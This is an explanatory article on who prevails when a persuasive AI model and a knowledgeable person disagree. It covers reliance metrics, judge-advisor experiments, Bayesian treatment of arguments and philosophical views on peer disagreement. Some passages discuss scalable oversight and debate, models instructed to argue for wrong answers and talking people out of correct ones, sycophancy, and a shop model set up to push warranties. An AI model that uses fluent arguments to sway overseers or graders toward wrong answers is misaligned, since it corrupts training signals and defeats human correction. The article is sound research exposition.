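# Who wins when a persuasive model and a knowledgeable human disagree

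## What counts as a disagreement between a person and a model, and as winning it?

People increasingly settle questions with the help of AI models that give answers and reasons in ordinary language. When the person and the model disagree, someone has to choose one answer before anyone can act. Psychologists, human-computer interaction researchers and AI safety researchers study whose answer people end up using and whose they should have used, which may differ.

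In an invented case, a nurse with twenty years on surgical wards checks on a man the day after his abdominal operation. She senses that he is getting worse but cannot say what gives her that impression. The ward's AI model, working from his chart, rates him stable and lists four reasons: his blood pressure has held steady for six hours, his oxygen saturation is 96%, he has no fever, and his pain score fell after the last dose. She can wake the doctor on call or wait for the next routine check.

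It would take many such nights to learn how accurate each party is. The model's four reasons don't show it, since a model could produce four equally tidy ones for a patient who was bleeding internally. Arguing well is separate from being accurate, and the model plainly argues better here, because the nurse has no argument to offer. Who has the final say depends on the hospital. It might let the nurse decide after reading the model's reasons, or it might rule that any worry, from her or from the model, is enough to wake the doctor. Either rule is a reconciliation protocol, a fixed procedure for reaching one answer when a person and a model have given different ones. The quality of the model's argument matters only under the first rule, where it may settle the decision.

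Whichever side's answer becomes the final one wins the disagreement, even if that answer is wrong. The man may die if the model wins with a wrong answer, whereas a doctor loses some sleep if the nurse does.

### The four cases

Suppose that the question has just two possible answers, stable or deteriorating, and that the truth comes out later. Four combinations are then possible.

| Person's first answer | Model's answer | What ought to happen | The possible error |
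|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Both keep the answer they share | Abandoning a correct answer for no reason |
| Wrong | Wrong | Somebody looks again | Nobody notices, because the two agree |
| Right | Wrong | The person holds out | Over-reliance: adopting the model's wrong answer |
| Wrong | Right | The person gives way | Under-reliance: rejecting the model's right answer |

When the person and the model are both right or both wrong, they agree, so only cases where exactly one of them is right can test a protocol for reconciling their answers. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) applies this point in an experiment that showed participants advice only when it contradicted their first choice, because none of ten students in a pre-study had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. The pre-study was small, and a drawback of the design is that participants knew any advice meant a disagreement.

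Not all researchers count this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should. Ten of the studies look only at the advice and the final answer, so they count a person who starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong as over-relying. Another ten leave that person out because nobody can tell whether she followed the advice or already thought the same thing. The narrower count is better for judging who wins a disagreement, since a person who agreed with the model from the start had no different answer to give up.

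The table is a simplification. With more than two possible answers, the parties can disagree and both be wrong. For example, the nurse suspects a bleed and the model's output points to dehydration, but the man has an infection, so neither answer will help him. Agreement can also be dangerous. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. The same paper concerns personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer, and without one, nobody can fill in the table's "right" and "wrong" entries.

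### Counting who gives way

The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) excludes every question on which the person's first answer matched the model's, then counts how often the person switched to the model's answer on the rest. A single overall rate is of little use because it mixes sensible concessions with bad ones. We therefore need one switch rate for disagreements in which the model is right and another for those in which it is wrong. The truth advantage is the first rate minus the second.

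A made-up example shows why it matters to separate switches by whether the model is right. Two nurses each disagree with the model 100 times, and the model is right in 60 of those disagreements. Nurse A switches to the model's answer in 45 of the 60 cases where it is right and in 10 of the 40 where it is wrong. Nurse B switches in 33 of the 60 and 22 of the 40. Both switch 55 times, but A's switch rate is 75% when the model is right and 25% when it is wrong, a truth advantage of 50 percentage points. B's switch rate is 55% either way, so B's truth advantage is zero. A ends up with the right answer 75 times and B 51 times.

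Over-reliance, as a rate, is the switch rate when the model is wrong. Under-reliance is the share of disagreements in which the model is right and the person refuses to switch. It follows that

truth advantage = 1 − over-reliance − under-reliance.

The truth advantage is zero for a person who always or never gives way to the model. It depends on whether the person can tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two related ratios in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of cases in which a person who began wrong moves to the model's right answer. "Relative self-reliance" is the share in which a person who began right stays right against wrong advice. For questions with two possible answers, the truth advantage is the sum of these ratios minus one.

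Overall accuracy can rise while the truth advantage does not change. If a model is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will make them right more often, as happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) with a model that was correct in 75% of trials. A more demanding goal is complementarity, in which person and model together are more accurate than either alone. A pair with a truth advantage of zero cannot reach it, because its accuracy on disagreements falls between the person's and the model's.

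All of these measures concern behavior. Trust is an attitude, and behavior doesn't always reflect it. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may think little of a system and still have to rely on it.

### How researchers stage a disagreement

Most studies of advice use a procedure called the judge-advisor system. A participant answers a question, receives an advisor's answer, and then answers again. The participant is the judge, a term for any person or weaker model that must decide after hearing the arguments. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people who had gone through this procedure, which they call the most common way to measure advice-taking.

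In the classic judge-advisor experiment, the answers are numbers, and researchers compute the "weight of advice", which is the distance the judge moved divided by the distance between the judge's first estimate and the advisor's. A judge who guesses that two cities are 300 kilometers apart, hears 400 and settles on 330 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. Experiments with AI advisors adopted the same framework. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) dates the surge in these experiments to around 2020. They typically used systems that output a single label, such as "genuine" or "deceptive" for a product review. Because people can't move partway toward a label, researchers count how often they switch answers.

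Researchers can observe a change of mind only if people answer before seeing the model's answer, so 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the two-step procedure. At work, people often see the model's answer from the start. Twenty of the studies also used lay people or crowd workers, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in the nurse. The older research on human advisors has a similar problem. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles and describes the typical laboratory study as one in which students or lay people take advice from anonymous strangers and decide within minutes. The nurse, by contrast, has a professional reputation, a patient in front of her and a model she will use again tomorrow.

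Even a recorded switch may not be caused by the advisor, since someone who was guessing may change her answer on a second look. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) allows for this with a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence in her first answer, from 0 to 1. The formula assumes that the rate of chance switching falls from one half when a person has no confidence to zero when she is certain. A comparison group that answered twice without advice would measure that rate directly.

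Conversation changes the experiment, and some studies stop short of it. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation mentioned to show that they had read it. Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 reasoning questions with two options each, then discuss five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each before answering again. In one of their experiments, some participants instead got only a line stating which answer was correct. Comparing them with the participants who had a conversation separates the influence of the model's answer alone from the influence of its argument.

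Reasons matter here because not knowing an advisor's reasons is a common explanation for why people usually give advice too little weight. Bailey and colleagues explain that people know why they hold their own view but not why the advisor holds another. A conversation gives them the advisor's reasons. The nurse may even have better access to the model's reasons than to her own, since she has the model's in full and hardly any of her own in words.

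A conversation also lets the person ask questions and the model change its answer in reply, which makes it harder to say who won. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to each question beforehand, then had people state their own answers, talk to the model and answer again. They read the 72 conversations in which the person ended up right although the model's recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the correct answer during the conversation. Whether those people beat the model or followed it depends on which of its answers one counts. Jones and colleagues largely avoid this problem by instructing the model which side to argue, which makes the setup somewhat less realistic. They also leave open whether conversation should help or hurt, because it gives people more evidence of how competent an advisor is but also gives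 the advisor more room for rhetoric.

### What acts on the person, and on the model

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, covers errors of both omission and commission. The nurse would make an error of omission if she never checked on the man because no alarm had sounded, and an error of commission if she dismissed her worry because the model rated him stable.

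Her worry may be tacit knowledge, which a person can use to judge a case but cannot fully state. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, wrote of "things that we know but cannot tell". His examples include recognizing a face and diagnosing a disease at the bedside. Her worry may also be tiredness, and a colleague who hears only "he doesn't look right" will find it hard to tell the difference.

The model's four reasons, by contrast, are fluent, meaning that they are easy to read and follow. Readers can mistake that ease for a sign of truth, although a model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

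Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. If the nurse had typed that she was worried, a sycophantic model might have given her four reasons to worry, and the disagreement would have ended without anyone learning more about the patient. A humble tone is a poor guide to whether a model has conceded anything. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who pushed back, and found that apology and validation accompanied unchanged claims as often as revised ones. Models can also be too stubborn. In one test in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a model usually kept a wrong answer labeled as the AI's instead of accepting a physician's correct one.

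### Why this matters for overseeing AI

AI developers rely on people to approve, grade and correct what models produce, and they use some of those judgments in training. If a grader knows the right answer but gives in to a persuasive case for a wrong one, the wrong answer gets a good grade, and training on that grade can make similar answers more common. This kind of oversight works only if people who are right can stick to their answer when a model argues for a wrong one.

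The difficulty grows as models improve. Recchia and colleagues describe a trap in which people most want AI's help where expert human judgment is scarce or unreliable, yet need human judgment to be confident that the AI is reliable there. Researchers working on "scalable oversight" look for procedures that let a weaker but trusted judge check a stronger model that nobody yet has reason to trust. In a consultancy, one model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers. Recchia and colleagues note that debate can succeed only if truthful arguments have a systematic edge in persuading the judge, which means a truth advantage above zero.

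Consultancy experiments often assign the model's side at random, so the model argues for the truth half the time and a judge who always defers to it is right half the time. In ordinary use, a model gives its own answer and may be right far more often. Deferring then looks sensible, and often is, so the judge is less inclined to resist when the model is wrong. Recchia and colleagues designed their experiments around this situation, telling participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always.

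Lawmakers have so far concentrated on who has the final say. The European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The nurse could have every right to overrule the model but see no cause to do so after reading four good reasons for its answer.

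## When should the person give way?

The best guide to whether the nurse should give way is how often she and the model have each been right about patients like this one. Suppose the hospital has kept records. Let h be her accuracy, the share of patients she judges correctly on her own, and m the model's. On a question with two possible answers, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely, the chance that only the model is right is m(1 − h), and the chance that only the nurse is right is h(1 − m). It follows that

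P(model right | disagreement) = m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)].

If the nurse is right 70% of the time and the model 90%, only the model is right for 27% of patients and only the nurse for 7%. They therefore disagree on 34% of patients, and the model is right in 79% of those disagreements (27 of 34). A disagreement lowers the model's chance of being right from 90% to 79% and the nurse's from 70% to 21%. When the two are equally accurate (h = m), each is right in 50% of their disagreements, whether both are excellent or barely better than chance.

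The two accuracies should describe cases like the one at hand, which may differ from the average. For example, records might show that when this nurse gets this feeling about a patient, she is right 95% of the time, while the model is right on 90% of such patients. When they disagree, the model has only a 32% chance of being right, so she should keep to her own judgment even though she can't explain it.

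### Shared errors and questions with many answers

Errors are seldom independent, because a hard case tends to be hard for everyone. Let Dm be the share of cases in which only the model is right and Dh the share in which only the person is. The model's accuracy, m, is Dm plus the share in which both are right, and the person's accuracy, h, is Dh plus that same share, so Dm − Dh = m − h whether or not errors are independent. For given accuracies, more shared errors therefore reduce Dm and Dh by the same amount, which makes disagreements rarer and the more accurate party right in a larger share of them. If the model in the example failed only on patients whom the nurse also misjudged, Dh would be zero and she should give way every time. Even if it failed only on patients she judged correctly, it would be right in 75% of disagreements.

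*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared panels of three people with a Claude Sonnet model on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The panels were right on 62.5% of the questions and the model on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, exactly one side would have been right on about 46% of the questions. The actual figure was 28%, with only the model right on 15.5% and only the people right on 12.7%. Because both sides often got the same questions wrong, there were over a third fewer cases in which one could have corrected the other. When exactly one side was right, it was the model 55% of the time, close to the 53% that independence predicts, because the two sides were about equally accurate.

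When a question has many possible answers, the formula still holds for disagreements in which one party is right, but both can also be wrong in different ways. Suppose the 70% nurse and the 90% model never make the same mistake. They then disagree in 37% of cases, of which the model is right in 73%, the nurse in 19% and neither in 8%. On very hard questions, both are wrong in most disagreements. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, to lay people and to GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The people's majority answer was right 12.5% of the time and the model's 19.3%. If their errors were independent and never coincided, both would be wrong in about 72% of their disagreements. Someone forced to choose between the two should still prefer the model's answer,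 but asking somebody else would be wiser.

### What the person gains by giving way

Let a be the person's switch rate when only the model is right, and b the switch rate when only she is. If she keeps every answer that she and the model share, she ends up right whenever both were right, in a share a of the cases where only the model was, and in a share 1 − b of the cases where only she was. Adding these up gives a final accuracy of h + a·Dm − b·Dh, so

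gain over the person alone = a·Dm − b·Dh.

If a model persuades equally well whether it is right or wrong, a and b equal a common switch rate, s. The gain is then s(Dm − Dh), which equals s(m − h). Since s cannot exceed 1, the pair can never be more accurate than the better party alone. A person who cannot tell the model's good answers from its bad ones should therefore always give way if the model is more accurate and never if it is less accurate.

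The table works this out for h = 0.7 and m = 0.9, with independent errors.

| What the person does | a | b | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives way | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Gives way often, without discrimination | 0.8 | 0.8 | 86% |
| Always gives way | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Discriminates fairly well | 0.7 | 0.2 | 87.5% |
| Discriminates very well | 0.9 | 0.2 | 92.9% |

The person with rates of 0.7 and 0.2 has a truth advantage of 50 percentage points, yet she would still do better by always accepting the model's answer. She rightly refuses to switch in 5.6% of all cases and wrongly refuses in 8.1%. When they disagree, the model is right almost four times as often as it is wrong, so she must be quite discerning for her refusals to help more than they hurt. At rates of 0.9 and 0.2, her wrong refusals fall to 2.7% of cases, and the pair is more accurate than the model alone.

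An overall switch rate doesn't show whether a person switched in the right cases, as with the two nurses who each switched 55 times. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two-thirds of the time and whose advice people follow two-thirds of the time. Their final accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third of the advice they reject. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why people reject advice they should have followed. A person may misjudge how accurate the model is in general, in which case telling her its record may help. Or she may know the record and still choose badly, perhaps because she has little motivation to work through the information available.

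Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a general version of the condition. As long as people keep their answer when the model agrees with it, the pair outperforms both the person and the model if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when she refuses to give way, and also when she gives way. They then examined seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's diagnosis and decided again.

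In one of the seven, medical professionals read electrocardiograms with the help of a simulated AI system. The clinicians were initially right in 59% of 840 decisions and the system in 70%. They switched in 71 of the 173 cases where only the system was right and in 12 of the 83 where only they were. That is a truth advantage of 27 points. By the formula, the gain is (71 − 12)/840, or 7 points, which matches their final accuracy of 66%. They would have done better to always copy the system. In another study, endoscopists assessed video clips of growths in the colon with a real AI tool. The tool's accuracy was 73% and theirs was initially 77%. They switched in 77% of the cases where only the tool was right and 36% of those where only they were, and their final accuracy was 80%, higher than either alone.

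Only three of the seven studies produced complementarity, and in all three the clinicians were more accurate than the AI to begin with. The other four failed because clinicians rejected most of the AI's good advice. Campagner and colleagues attribute these failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong system makes people gradually less willing to correct it. By their own counts, however, clinicians in each of the four studies corrected the system well enough, keeping at least 84% of the right answers that it contradicted.

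### A verdict and an argument are different evidence

So far we have considered only the model's answer, but the nurse also has the model's reasons. Persuasive reasons can be much weaker evidence than a track record, though it's easy to give them the same weight. Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. It multiplies a person's prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if one answer is true divided by its probability if the other is true.

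Take a person who is 70% sure of her answer, which is odds of 7 to 3 in its favor. A model that is right 90% of the time contradicts her. Such a model gives the contrary verdict nine times as often when it is true as when it is false, so her odds should fall to 7 to 27, and her confidence to 21%. (This is the nurse's 21% again, since the calculation is the same.)

Suppose she hears a polished argument against her answer from a speaker whose verdict she doesn't know. The speaker can produce such an argument 95% of the time when its side is true and 90% of the time when its side is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the argument should lower her confidence only from 70% to 69%. If she ends up at 40%, most of the drop is due to the speaker's fluency. A clumsy argument from the same speaker would be more informative. The speaker would produce one 5% of the time when its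 side is true and 10% of the time when its side is false, so her confidence in her own answer should rise to 82%.

An argument's polish deserves almost no weight, but the argument may still point to a fact that she can check, such as a blood count she had overlooked. That fact has its own likelihood ratio, which may be large.

A verdict counts as evidence only if the speaker would probably have given a different one had the truth been different. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly compares another person's belief to litmus paper, whose red color is evidence of acid because the paper reliably turns red in acid. When an experimenter flips a coin to decide which side a model will argue, as in many consultancy studies, the model argues that a patient is stable just as often when the patient is dying as when the patient is fine. The likelihood ratio of its position is therefore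 exactly 1, even if the model is right 90% of the time when it chooses its own answer.

Incentives have the same effect by degrees. Suppose a shop's AI model advises customers on whether to buy an extended warranty. Half the time it gives an honest assessment, which is right in 90% of cases, and half the time it recommends the warranty regardless, because the shop set it up that way. It then recommends the warranty in 95% of the cases where buying makes sense and 55% of those where it doesn't. A customer who was 70% sure that the warranty was a waste of money should drop to 57% on hearing the recommendation, rather than to the 21% that would be justified if every assessment were honest. Advice against buying is still nine times as likely when the warranty is a waste of money as when it isn't, because only the honest assessments ever advise against it. Similarly, if a sycophantic model tends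 to agree with everyone, its agreement is weak evidence, but its disagreement deserves attention.

Even when the nurse ought to accept that the model is probably right, she may not have to act on its answer. Suppose she now puts the chance that the man is deteriorating at 21%, and that missing it would be twenty times as bad as waking a doctor for nothing. She should then call whenever the chance exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%, so at 21% she should still call.

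### What philosophers say about disagreement between equals

When h = m, the formula gives each party a 50% chance of being right. Since the early 2000s, philosophers have argued over whether a person should accept that figure when she has examined the evidence herself and it still seems to favor her answer. They call someone who is as well informed as she is, and as good at judging the matter, an "epistemic peer".

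Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates a share of $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and each has been right about equally often when they disagreed. Christensen thinks it clear that each should now become less sure of their own figure and take the other's more seriously. He also thinks each should give the two figures roughly equal credence, though he allows that this is perhaps less obvious. He extends the point to two weather forecasters with equally good records, where the evidence calls for judgment as well as arithmetic.

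Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this "equal weight view" by imagining two friends who consider themselves equally good judges and watch a long series of horse races without ever learning the official results. Suppose one of them were entitled to be 70% confident in her own call each time they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, she could conclude that she had been right about seventy times and was therefore the better judge. Elga calls it absurd that she could learn anything about their abilities just by comparing her opinions with her friend's and siding with herself.

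Kelly objects that the equal weight view throws away the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a hypothesis only to degree 0.2. One person reads it correctly and holds 0.2, while the other badly misreads it and holds 0.8. Splitting the difference takes both to 0.5 and gives no weight to the fact that one of them read the evidence correctly. In a worse case, the evidence supports 0.3 and two careless peers arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They settle on 0.8, and on the equal weight view they are now reasonable to believe something that neither had good grounds for.

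In earlier work, Kelly suggested that whoever judged the evidence correctly may stand firm. He later moved to a compromise, the "total evidence view", on which both the original evidence and the opinions of peers count. His example is a mathematician who has a valid proof that colleague after colleague rejects. She should lose some confidence, because she knows she makes mistakes and their reaction is a sign of one. But a proof is very strong evidence, and one colleague's doubts shouldn't lower her confidence to 50%.

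The dispute depends on whether a person can make use of the fact that her reasons are better. Kelly concedes that good and bad reasoning may feel exactly the same from the inside, but denies that this makes them equally good. He may be right about what makes a belief reasonable, but "hold firm if your reasons are better" is a poor instruction for a hospital ward, because people with worse reasons will follow it just as confidently. A reconciliation protocol has to rely on evidence visible from outside, such as track records, and this favors Elga. However, Elga explains only what to do once people have estimated how reliable an advisor is. He says openly that he has no substantive answer on how to make that estimate, a problem familiar to courts from expert witnesses.

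Philosophers haven't settled when a person should give way. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone accepts the equal weight view, so by its own standard anyone who accepts it must become less confident in it. *More Hope for Conciliationism* defends moving toward a peer's opinion, but acknowledges that the idea has had a mostly negative reception since its early years.

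### When the two are not equals

Philosophers disagree much less about unequal parties. Christensen says that he should change his belief if his friend has more evidence or is likely to be better at responding to it. Kelly notes that a student whose teacher is better at assessing arguments will be right more often by believing what the teacher believes than by working it out alone. Elga extends the equal weight view to superiors and inferiors. On his view, a person's confidence that she is right should equal the probability she would have assigned, before the disagreement, to being right if the two disagreed in these circumstances. When a question has two possible answers and the parties' errors are independent, that probability is one minus the result of the formula at the start of this section.

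The phrase "in these circumstances" matters because circumstances can give one friend reason to trust herself more. She may do so on a hot day, for example, if she knows that the other can't think straight in hot weather. In a variant of the restaurant case, one friend gets $28 and the other gets $280 for a modest dinner. Elga's view permits the first friend to dismiss $280, because she would have said beforehand that when a peer's answer strikes her as insane, the peer is probably wrong. The nurse's strong feeling about a patient can also count as a circumstance, provided that somebody has checked how often such feelings turn out to be right. Her detailed reasoning about this patient can't count, because it is what the disagreement is about.

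A better judge may also lack information. Elga imagines a forecaster whom he trusts completely but who doesn't know that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should believe what she would believe if she knew, rather than adopt her actual forecast. Similarly, the nurse on the ward should ask what the model would answer if it had her observations as well as the chart. If she has noticed that the man's skin is clammy, she can type that in and find out. An impression that she can't describe is harder to add, so she has to guess how much it would change the answer.

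For a growing range of questions, the model is now more likely to be right than the person, even when the person is an expert. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with a checkable answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and able to write its own code, solved 49. Its score was lower at first because its answers to several of the problems differed from the experts'. When the team went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every disputed case.

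The experts were right to give way, because they had redone the calculation and found their own mistake. An expert who had trusted her first solution would have marked a right answer wrong. But the experts had reason to recheck only where Astra disagreed with them. If Astra and an expert made the same error, the expert marked the wrong answer correct.

How readily an expert should give way also depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, solved 27 of the same 50 problems. If a physicist gets 90% of such problems right and her errors are independent of the models', then in disagreements where one side is right, she would be right about 16% of the time against Astra and about 88% against DeepSeek.

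These accuracies apply to well-defined calculations. Chandra and colleagues found current agents much weaker at deciding which problems are worth solving and at switching to a more tractable one when stuck, though they stress that this is an impression from experience that they could not quantify. Nobody has a value of m to put into the formula for decisions like these.

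## Whose answer survives once the model has argued its case?

Jones and colleagues measured how often people actually give way after a model has argued with them. They ran four experiments built on their 30 reasoning questions, and registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before analyzing any data. The questions cover physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One is which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. (It moves forward.) People discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a GPT model instructed to argue for a particular answer.

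The model built a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. People who got feedback learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the person's own answer. The table shows each group's switch rate, which is the share of people who adopted the model's answer in that conversation.

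| Experiment | Feedback | Question in the last conversation | Model right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | One the person was unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | One the person was unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | One the person had right and felt sure about | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | One the person had right and felt sure about | 38% | – | 48% |
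| 4 | Yes | One the person felt sure about, rightly or wrongly | 90% | 55% | – |

### How much the participants knew

The 123 psychology students in Experiment 1 switched to the model's answer in 79% of the final disagreements. Those who had just seen the model get four questions wrong in a row still switched 61% of the time. However, the students had little knowledge to give up. They initially got 49% of the 30 questions right, about the same as guessing. For the last conversation, Jones and colleagues chose a question each student was very unsure about, and average confidence was 21 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their chance baseline implies that 40% of students would have switched anyway. Conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and nobody earned anything for a right answer. Experiment 2 used the same procedure without feedback. Both experiments show that a model can easily persuade people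 who don't know the answer, which is a much weaker result than showing that it can talk people out of something they know.

In Experiment 3, which had 420 students, the last conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Of the students who talked with the model, 42% gave up their right answer. Others saw only a line stating that the other answer was correct, and 17% of them switched. The model's argument therefore accounted for most of the switching among students who talked with it.

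Even these students may not have known much about the question. Of all answers given with a confidence of 90 or more, 45% were wrong, so some of the confident right answers were probably lucky intuitions. Students who rated themselves more expert in a subject answered its questions more accurately, but they were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so few participants had real expertise.

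### What feedback changes

Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 2, a model that had been wrong four times in a row won 89% of the final disagreements, and one that had been right four times won 90%. In Experiment 3, the always-wrong model talked 48% of students out of a right answer they felt sure about, compared with 38% for the always-right model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

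Students somewhat resisted false arguments. In the early conversations of Experiment 3 without feedback, they switched in 81% of disagreements when the model was right and 48% when it was wrong. But after four conversations with a model that was always wrong, students were no warier of it in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to resist one argument but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

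People who get feedback can estimate a model's accuracy from its record. If they start with no idea how accurate it is, they can use Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an estimate of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s right answers in n attempts. Four right answers out of four give an estimate of 83%, and none out of four gives 17%. On a question with two options, an answer from a model that is right 17% of the time is good evidence for the other option. By this reasoning, a student in Experiment 1 with no view of her own should have followed the always-right model and done the opposite of what the always-wrong one recommended. A student who began by thinking that such models are usually right would need to see more than four errors before her estimate fell that low. But the students who had the always-wrong model rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, and most of them followed it anyway.

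*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail. A person's stated belief about the AI may not change, it may change too little, or it may change without affecting how much she relies on the AI. The students' low ratings fit the third. If people already know that a model is unreliable, showing them more of its errors may do little good, and they may need help using that knowledge to decide.

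People learn more from feedback when they get a lot of it and the model offers no argument. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right from its confidence score alone. The AI was right half the time. When it was systematically overconfident, people learned to discount high scores, and their accuracy rose from 55% over the first ten trials to 87% over the last ten of 50. In another group, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. That group's accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members never properly learned the pattern, compared with under 15% in the other groups. Students facing an always-wrong advisor also had to treat advice as a reason to believe the opposite, but they had only four examples to learn from.

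Feedback can also make people easier to mislead. In Experiment 3, a model that had always been right argued for a wrong answer. It persuaded 67% of the students who had received feedback and 38% of those who hadn't. The students with feedback had learned that the model was right both times it contradicted them, and that they could be wrong about things they felt sure of. It was reasonable for them to follow it a third time, though they gave up a right answer by doing so. People defer more to a model with a good track record, so they will also follow it when it makes one of its rare mistakes.

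Outside the laboratory, people seldom get prompt and clear feedback. Jones and colleagues note that the results of financial or dietary advice may take a long time to appear and may have many causes. In a hospital, early treatment can also prevent feedback. If the nurse wakes the doctor and he treats the patient early, the patient may never deteriorate, and she won't find out whether she was right to worry.

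### Does it help the model to be right?

In Experiment 1, the model won 76% of the final disagreements when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To get a larger sample, Jones and colleagues pooled first and last conversations from the four experiments, leaving out those in which the model's accuracy was tied to its earlier record. In these 677 disagreements, people switched 81% of the time when the model was right and 71% when it was wrong, a truth advantage of 10 percentage points.

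The truth advantage depended on how sure people were at the start. In the statistical fit, it was about 1 point for people with a confidence of 50 and about 17 points for those with a confidence of 90. Confidence mainly protected people who were right. Their predicted switch rate fell from 82% at a confidence of 50 to 60% at 90, while for people who were wrong it fell only from 83% to 77%. This protection is of limited use, because people gave just 21% of their answers with a confidence of 90 or more, and they probably consult models mostly about things they are unsure of.

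The truth advantage also required a conversation. In Experiment 3, students without feedback who saw only the line naming an answer switched in 25% of early disagreements when the line was right and 32% when it was wrong. A conversation lets people test the case for an answer, and some wrong answers are very hard to defend. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, so the jar is half full on day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. If we leave out the conversations in which a model conceded, the pooled truth advantage falls from 10 points to 8 and narrowly misses statistical significance. But the lower figure probably underestimates the advantage, because the person's knowledge of the subject may be what made the model concede.

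*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference between true and false arguments. In the main study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, or another participant. For each question, the software randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were arguing for. Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that. The figures for human persuaders were 85.1% and 35.4%.

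A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3, an open-weight Chinese model. The next table compares all three kinds of persuader on the questions used in both studies. It omits the main study's forecasting questions, which had no known answer when people took the quiz.

| Persuader | Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it |
|---|---|---|
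| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% |
| Paid human | 89.8% | 28.2% |

DeepSeek was clearly more persuasive than the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human persuaders took part in the earlier study.

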